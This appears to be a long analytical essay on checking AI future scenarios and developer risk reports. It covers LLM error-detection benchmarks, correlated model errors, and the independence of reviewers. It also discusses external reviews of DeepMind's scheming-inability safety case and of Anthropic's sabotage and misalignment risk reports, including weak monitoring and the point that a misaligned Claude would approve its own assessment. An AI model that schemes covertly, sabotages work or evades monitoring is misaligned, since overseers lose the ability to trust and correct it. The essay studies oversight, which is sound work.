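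Detailed instructions generally helped the models find many more errors, as checklists did for people. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% of the astrophysics errors with a one-sentence request for a referee report and 53.3% with 978 lines of instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 11.9% to 37.3%. GPT-5.5 barely changed on the astrophysics papers but gained 17 percentage points on the machine-learning ones. The instructions don't have to be so long. With a concise version, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics, more than with the full version, and 76.1% in machine learning, fewer than with the full version.

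Fuller instructions also raised the detection rate when Zubeldia and colleagues let Claude work as an agent that could run programs and fetch papers. Given the short request, it read the astrophysics papers and replied without writing any scripts to check them. Given the full instructions, it wrote 21 scripts, and its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%. But it never fetched the cited papers, although it could have. Skepthical, which has to fetch them, found 46.7% of the citation errors, compared with the agent's 26.7%. Anyone who wants a model to compare a scenario with its appendices should require it to open them.

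Errors of omission remain the hardest to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. GPT-5.5 found 71, and the weakest of the eleven systems found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. In a scenario, the equivalents are missing causes, such as a treaty with no means of verification. Asking "What has to exist before this can happen?" probably works better for finding these than asking for contradictions.

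Real errors are a better test than planted ones because nobody designed them to be findable. Jayaram and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and PAT, which uses the same model, on 29 errors in mathematical arguments from the SPOT papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single run, and PAT found 89.7%. SPOT's original figure of 21.1% is only loosely comparable because it came from stricter grading. The gain from 55.2% to 89.7% is more informative because only the procedure changed, though 29 errors is a small sample.

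Some recent systems find few errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several on 115 papers, each with one planted error in its reasoning, and the best system found only 27% of the errors. Most failures occurred because a system overlooked numerical inconsistencies, confused what caused what, or noted an error in its log but left it out of the final review. The *BMJ* reviewer who stopped at three fatal flaws did something similar to this last failure. A scenario team should therefore ask for the log as well as the review.

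Old or small models can miss almost every error. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-VL found 1% of the numerical contradictions when it had only the text and 3% when it also had the figures. Another open model, Pixtral-Large, found 36% with only the text and 20% with the figures. Neither model found any cases where the text had reversed a trend. Overall, error detection was worse with figures than without, so a reviewer who wants a model to check a scenario's charts may get better results by supplying the underlying numbers.

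### How many of the alarms are right

A system that flags everything would find every contradiction but wouldn't be useful, so Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each reviewer clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. Excluding two small models, fewer than 9% of the problems each system reported in astrophysics were clearly false, while the rates in machine learning ranged from 3.5% to 22.7%. GPT-5.5, the most successful detector in machine learning, had 9 false alarms among its 69 reported problems (13%), and Skepthical had a rate of 4%.

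False alarms were most common in mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of objections in the mixed group that includes contradictions. The low rate in the mixed group is encouraging for scenario review, but these figures exclude objections that the judges found ambiguous, and the judges were mostly other language models.

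Human judges rated PAT's feedback less favorably. Google offered PAT to authors who were about to submit papers to two computer science conferences, and Jayaram and colleagues surveyed 857 of them. Of those surveyed, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, though more than 90% at both found it mostly or very helpful. The survey and the earlier result measure different things, since an author may dislike a page of comments that contains only two mistakes. PAT was also running on an older model at the time of the survey. A scenario team can probably expect a result between the two.

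| Test | Errors | Best system found | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 70.6% | 2.8% of that system's alarms clearly false |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81.1% | 13% of that system's alarms clearly false |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real | 89.7% | 56–65% of surveyed authors called feedback mostly or entirely factual |
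| *ProReviewer* | 115 planted | 27% | None for this test |

Even a system that raises few false alarms can produce many comments to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 on each, and only about seven per paper concerned a planted error. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

Running a model again gives a person more reports to check. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that reports ten problems per run, with a 10% chance that they include a critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to read about 100 reports to find, on average, one critical error. The researchers accept that repeated runs find more errors overall, but in Litvak's experiment three runs of the same model found nothing that one run had missed.

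A reviewer can also test a model without knowing the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for sets of answers that break a simple rule. For example, GPT-4 gave forecasts in which sporting records got worse from one year to the next, so at least one of those forecasts must be wrong. In a consistency review, the reviewer can ask the model whether claim 4 conflicts with claim 7, and later whether claim 7 conflicts with claim 4. If the answers differ, a person should read both passages.

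### Whether models miss the same errors

Asking a second model is cheap. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper, and one commercial service cost about $50. The second opinion is much less useful if both models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

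Litvak's results are more encouraging. The best model found 71 errors, the general-purpose models together found 91, and adding the two commercial services raised this to 93. The models therefore often missed different errors from one another. Their misses were still far from independent, since eleven systems with unrelated misses would together have caught almost every error.

Both findings can be true. Kim's and Goel's groups mostly studied questions with a fixed set of answers, where models that share a misconception give the same answer. A reviewer searching a long document can also miss an error while focusing on something else, and different models may focus on different things. A second model from another company is therefore likely to help catch oversights, but less likely to help catch a faulty premise that all the models accept.

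Models also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could often tell their own summaries from those of other models or people, and that models better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If a team drafts part of a scenario with one model, a different model should review that part. The same concern applies to the expert panel on Germany's energy transition, which used only one model.

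This research covers preferences and scores, and a model that favors its own prose in ratings might still report a contradiction in it. Experiments with planted errors could settle this by comparing how often a model finds contradictions in its own drafts and in drafts written by others.

### Planting errors in a real scenario

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. An editor could take a finished scenario, insert 20 contradictions of various kinds and give the result to several reviewers, some with claim lists and some without. Other reviewers would get the unaltered version, so the editor could count false alarms.

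A team could also plant contradictions in its own draft to estimate how many accidental ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 15 of the 20 planted contradictions and nine accidental ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers have found about 75% of the accidental ones. The draft therefore had about 12 accidental contradictions (9 / 0.75), and about three remain.

However, planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones, and when they are, the estimate is too low. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error. Some planted errors also turn out not to be errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 40 of theirs by hand in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* and found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

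The editor should also plant some omissions, since those were the errors every system missed. In *AI 2027*, the editor might delete the theft of Agent-2 and see whether any reviewer asks how DeepCent caught up. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and restore the original text before publication.

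## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer who wrote no part of a scenario can still lack independence. The authors may be paying the reviewer, the reviewer may share their view of the future, or some of the scenario's figures may come from the reviewer's research.

Independence matters most when the reviewer reports no contradictions, because readers then have to trust that the reviewer looked hard and would have reported any they found. If the reviewer does report a contradiction, anyone can check it against the text, even if the reviewer works for the authors or dislikes them.

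Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an extreme case. In its chapter on misalignment (the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend), Anthropic's own AI, Claude, reviews the assessment. An objection from Claude could be useful because people can check it, but its approval would be worth very little, since a misaligned Claude would probably approve too.

### Six conditions

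IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software and other systems, divides independence into three kinds. Checkers are technically independent if they took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They are managerially independent if they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine, and can report their findings without the developers' approval. They are financially independent if the developers don't control their budget and so can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

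Scenario teams need a slightly longer list, because a reviewer can share the authors' beliefs without ever having worked with them.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer wrote no part of the scenario | They read what they meant instead of what is on the page |
| Their income and career don't depend on the result | They soften objections or leave them out |
| The authors can't choose or remove them alone | Sympathetic reviewers get the job, and awkward ones lose it |
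| They use different assumptions and sources | They miss the same errors as the authors |
| They can see the models and evidence | They can't tell whether the story matches its supporting documents |
| They decide what to examine and what to publish | They never look at the weak parts, or readers never hear about them |

A reviewer can meet some of these conditions and fail others. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) came out with two reviews, one by METR and one by two Anthropic employees who are not among the report's main authors. The employees had some independence from the report but not from Anthropic, which paid them. They probably also understood Anthropic's systems better than any outsider, which is a good reason to have both reviews.

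Reviewers can gradually become authors. Anyone who proposed the second ending of CFG's arms-race scenario was no longer an outside reviewer of it, so a second round of review would have needed a new reviewer. In its 2004 bulletin on peer review, the US Office of Management and Budget similarly requires federal agencies to have important scientific documents reviewed by people who did not help develop them.

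A stake in the result doesn't have to be financial. A critic who has said publicly that advanced AI is decades away would enjoy finding a contradiction in *AI 2027*, and might report a strained reading as a plain error, but the authors can point to the text and reply. A reviewer who hopes for a job with the authors is more worrying, because they might keep quiet about an objection, and then nobody can reply to it.

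Authors can also get a friendly panel without trying to. Suppose ten people are qualified to review a scenario, and three of them would notice a particular flaw. If the authors pick five at random, the chance that they pick none of those three is about 8% (21 of the 252 possible groups). But if the authors invite only people they know, and they don't know any of those three, the chance is 100%.

A review is more independent when someone further removed from the work than its authors chooses the reviewers. Open Philanthropy, which solicited the first reviews of Carlsmith's report, was also his employer. The reviewers still disagreed with him by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of reviewers can't have shielded him much. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the August risk report but hadn't done so,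 according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

For the most influential assessments, the US bulletin also generally bars scientists employed by the sponsoring agency from reviewing. It directs agencies to seek a range of scientific perspectives, publish the reviewers' report and respond to it in writing. A scenario team could adopt most of these rules with little effort.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI-specific risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and that emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. A team that wants rules about independence therefore has to borrow them from older fields, where reviewers usually check a machine or a set of data rather than a scenario about the future.

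### Five similar reviewers or three different ones

Suppose each reviewer misses an error with probability 0.7, which is about the rate at which journal reviewers missed planted errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is 0.7ⁿ. With five reviewers, that is 17%.

Now suppose that 40% of the errors lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, perhaps because they all accept the same forecast, and that each reviewer misses half of the rest. Each one still misses 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the errors, so on their own they look exactly as good as before. But the share that all of them miss is now

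0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ,

which is 42% for five reviewers.

| Number of reviewers | All miss it, if misses are independent | All miss it, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 3 | 34% | 48% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 3% | 40% |

Three reviewers whose misses are independent do better than ten who share the blind spot. No number of similar reviewers can get below 40%.

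The difference arises because some errors are harder to catch than others. For two reviewers with the same strengths and weaknesses, the chance that both miss an error equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. Here the square is 0.49 and the variance is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, which add up to the 55% in the table. If every error were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the reviewers would do as well as independent ones.

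Two reviewers with opposite weaknesses can catch more errors than two whose misses are unrelated. Suppose half the errors in a scenario are technical and half are political. A machine-learning researcher misses 50% of the technical errors and 90% of the political ones, and a China specialist does the reverse, so each misses 70% overall. If their misses are unrelated within each kind of error, together they miss 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% for two reviewers who each miss 70% and whose misses are unrelated across all errors.

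This affects whom to invite next. If five reviewers share the blind spot, a sixth who also shares it lowers the combined miss rate from 42% to 41%. A sixth with the same 70% miss rate but no particular blind spot lowers it to 29%.

A shared blind spot can also make a review look more complete than it is. Suppose a scenario has 100 errors, and two reviewers each find 30, of which 15 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so if they assume the second also found half of all the errors, they will estimate a total of 60. Together they have found 45, so they will think 15 remain, when 55 do. The estimate leaves out the errors in the blind spot because neither reviewer finds any of them. An editor who plants errors to measure how many the reviewers catch will also overestimate how complete the review is, unless some of the planted errors are in the blind spot.

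All these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the size of the blind spot among people who review AI scenarios. The experiments described in the previous section show that language models tend to make the same mistakes. People who read the same blogs and use the same trend lines might be just as likely to share mistakes.

### CFG's expert group

CFG kept out reviewers with a commercial stake, but it paid less attention to where its experts' beliefs came from.

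The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took its starting point for training compute from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch also supplied a limit of 10²⁹ operations by 2030. CFG based its upper bound for each year mostly on the compute forecast published with *AI 2027*. It also compared its own growth rates, which start at 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, with that project's 3.4. Its expert group included Anson Ho of Epoch AI, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027*.

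CFG also used a story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 as an early guide to which factors to track. CFG's researchers met regularly with a study group that Convergence Analysis founded, and the expert group includes one person from Convergence and one who used to work there.

If the *AI 2027* forecast overestimates how many chips companies can make, CFG's upper bound is too high as well, and the forecasters who made that overestimate are the people least likely to object. The overlap also makes agreement hard to interpret. A reader who sees that CFG's fastest scenario grows at about the rate in *AI 2027* might think two groups had reached the same answer independently.

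However, the experts may never have reviewed these figures. CFG held its main feedback sessions in November 2024, and *AI 2027* came out the following April. If CFG added the projections after the sessions, the overlap was harmless only because the experts didn't review them.

CFG had good reason to invite these people anyway. Very few researchers have tried to forecast how much computing power AI companies will have in 2030, and most of those who have work in industry or at a handful of small organisations. If CFG had excluded everybody whose work it used, it might have ended up with reviewers who couldn't tell a bold figure from an absurd one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also written a detailed scenario, so they knew where such scenarios tend to go wrong. They also don't agree about everything, as their forecasts for the same milestones were several years apart.

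In rare cases, the US bulletin lets an agency use a government scientist it would otherwise have to exclude, if that person has essential expertise the agency can't find elsewhere. The agency must document the decision. CFG could similarly print, next to each reviewer's name, which of its inputs came from that reviewer's organisation. Somebody else should then check those inputs. An energy economist who has never read *AI 2027* could say whether the grid would support the training runs in Take-off, and would be unlikely to share the experts' assumptions about chips.

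The way a group works can also make its members think more alike. CFG describes its process as including elements of the Delphi method, which is listed in IEC 31010, an international guide to risk assessment techniques. In the standard form of that method, experts give their opinions separately and anonymously, see a summary of what the others think, and then revise. CFG's experts commented on shared drafts and took part in online discussions. Discussion has benefits, but the first comment on a shared draft suggests to everyone else what kind of problem to look for.

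### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. The argument is that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause such harm because it lacks at least one of these.

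In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) checked this argument from outside the company. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had almost no other contact with the company.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their own concerns. They then checked the logic of each step, with two of them each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. Together they worked out ways the model could cause harm before weighing DeepMind's evidence. Finally, they built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

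Many of their findings concern terms that DeepMind left undefined, which makes it hard to find contradictions in the claims that use them. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

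They then disputed the premise that only a very stealthy AI could do severe harm. Human employees under ordinary oversight have caused disasters by accident, with no stealth involved. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

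The second example, Knight Capital, doesn't fit the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because its $460 million loss is less than half their $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike is enough to make their point, and they may have meant Knight Capital only as a milder illustration. But they call it one of two "especially clear cases". Reviews need to be reviewed too, since this one was written by six careful people whose job was to find this sort of inconsistency in someone else's argument.

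The reviewers found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly at the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

Some of this criticism may be harsher than DeepMind deserved. Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, though they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on releasing the model or had published it as exploratory research. They also marked it down for breaking the rules of a framework for laying out such arguments. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop that framework. He had nothing to gain from DeepMind, but people who have built a method tend to think others should use it.

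The reviewers worked at a distance from DeepMind and couldn't find out whether it had done a full hazard analysis without publishing it, so they spent part of their three months making their own. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early on and asked for the missing documents. Even so, they recommend that reviewers do some of this analysis themselves before reading the developer's version, because people who have seen one list of hazards find it hard to think of others. For the same reason, they recommend that each reviewer make a separate assessment before the group discusses the case.

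They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counterbalance developers who would like it to be safe. A scenario reviewer could do the same by assuming that a draft contains at least ten contradictions and looking until they turn up, though this will produce some false alarms.

Barrett and colleagues want developers who have to keep some evidence private to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Scenario authors rarely have evidence that must stay private, but they do have unpublished spreadsheets.

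### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR has assessed several of them using nonpublic material. The reports depend on scenarios about how a model could cause a catastrophe, but they aren't scenarios themselves.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It published a review of each version, with an appendix explaining how the two differed, a better record than any of the scenario projects kept.

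The next review was more critical. In February Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR again reviewed two versions, and dealt with the problem of late edits by promising a further update if changes in the final public text affected its opinions.

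In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but that the risk was low mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider checking only the public report for inconsistencies could have missed this.

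The terms of METR's work have changed quickly.

| Arrangement | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| October review | The internal version of the risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| November review | The private report, other internal data, staff interviews | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Employee-level access, announced in October | Internal tools and systems, with company hardware and office space | Redact a few categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture |

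Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed some wording and points of method before publication but none of their conclusions. That is reassuring, but a veto has effects that nobody can observe. If Anthropic had blocked a review, the public might never have learned that it existed, so people can read only the reviews that the company let through. Reviewers may also leave out a sentence because they expect an argument about it.

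CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators had complained about this kind of influence. Under the new arrangement, six METR employees can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval.

For the November review, Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR compared the public report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research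 group says*. Only someone with access to both the report and its supporting evidence could have found this conflict between them.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted material includes an analysis of what might limit further acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

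That second reason is serious, since a safety review should not speed up AI development. But the company that gave it was about to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell how much of the text was redacted for each reason. METR could help by marking whether each redaction concerns trade secrets or danger.

#### How independent is METR?

KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. But those companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and its evaluations. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR would stay solvent but lose much of what makes its work valuable.

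METR's record suggests that it can criticise Anthropic without losing access. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months after METR found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate. METR's staff also hadn't expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so their finding went against their own assumptions. This evidence comes from one company and one reviewer, and it can't include evaluators whom no company ever invited.

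Independence also depends on the document under review. METR is a fairly independent reviewer of Anthropic's reports, but it would be much less independent in reviewing *AI 2027*, which uses METR's time-horizon trend as its starting point. Nikola Jurkovic, first author on METR's October review, also co-wrote the scenario's timeline model.

### How little developers offer for review

Outsiders can review a developer's risk scenarios only if the developer writes them down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, scoring each criterion from 0 to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

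Risk modelling means working out step by step how a danger could turn into harm. Meta scored 41% on it, xAI 31%, and the other companies between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. No company published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios, so a reviewer can't even check whether the numbers multiply correctly.

The companies' public commitments to internal checks were also weak. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some may do more in practice than they promise, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell without an independent audit.

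The ratings give credit for committing to third-party auditing, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn that credit and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence. A high score would therefore show that the company has promised an outside review, but not who chooses the reviewers, who pays them, or what they may publish.

The raters disclose a conflict of interest of their own. Most of them work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, with 24%, and second on governance. Favouritism could explain G42's score, but so could shared assumptions. The criteria come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the raters, so a policy that SaferAI helped to write would naturally contain what SaferAI looks for. That would raise the score even if everyone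 were honest. The raters published their reasons for all 780 scores, so somebody with no connection to G42 could rescore its policy and compare the results.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote these ratings, the DeepMind review and the paper on open problems in risk management, so the three are not entirely independent support for stricter outside review.

### Access, distance and uninvited critics

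METR believes deep access is worth having. In a June progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) writes that this access allowed one project to put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR has an incentive to tell its donors this, but the October and November reviews support the claim, since the private material changed what METR thought in both.

Reviewers who work in the same office as the authors may come to share their outlook. Colleagues pick up each other's vocabulary and explanations, so a claim that would puzzle an outsider stops seeming odd to them. The reviewers may know what the authors mean by "mostly aligned" and fail to notice that the text never explains it.

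How much access a reviewer needs depends on the question. A reviewer has to see Anthropic's monitoring to judge whether it works. Checking whether a scenario contradicts itself requires the final text, the appendices, the model with its code and inputs, and perhaps the earlier drafts, all of which the authors can email. Consistency reviewers can therefore stay separate from the authors without losing much information, which makes their job easier than METR's.

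When a scenario depends on private information, the team can split the work between two reviewers. One gets full access and checks the scenario against the evidence. The other gets only the public version and checks it for contradictions. Each should finish a list of problems before they talk. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A single reviewer with both drafts can at least ask whether the public version gives a fair impression, but it's difficult to read a text as a stranger would after seeing what is missing from it.

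Uninvited critics have the most distance from a scenario's authors. The *AI 2027* authors didn't choose titotal, who found the bugs in their timeline model, and couldn't have stopped the critique from appearing. Uninvited critics also choose what to examine, and titotal chose to go through the model's code.

Outside critics have disadvantages. They respond after publication, when journalists have already repeated the mistakes. They see only what has been published, and titotal could run the timeline model backwards only because the team had released its code. Nobody makes sure that they cover the whole text, so ten may write about the timeline and none about the economics. Many review famous scenarios and none review obscure ones, regardless of quality.

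Barrett and colleagues also worry that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all, so they tried to keep their own review constructive. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, paid its critics, but its own team decides which objections deserve the money. A third party could hold the prize fund and judge the objections instead.
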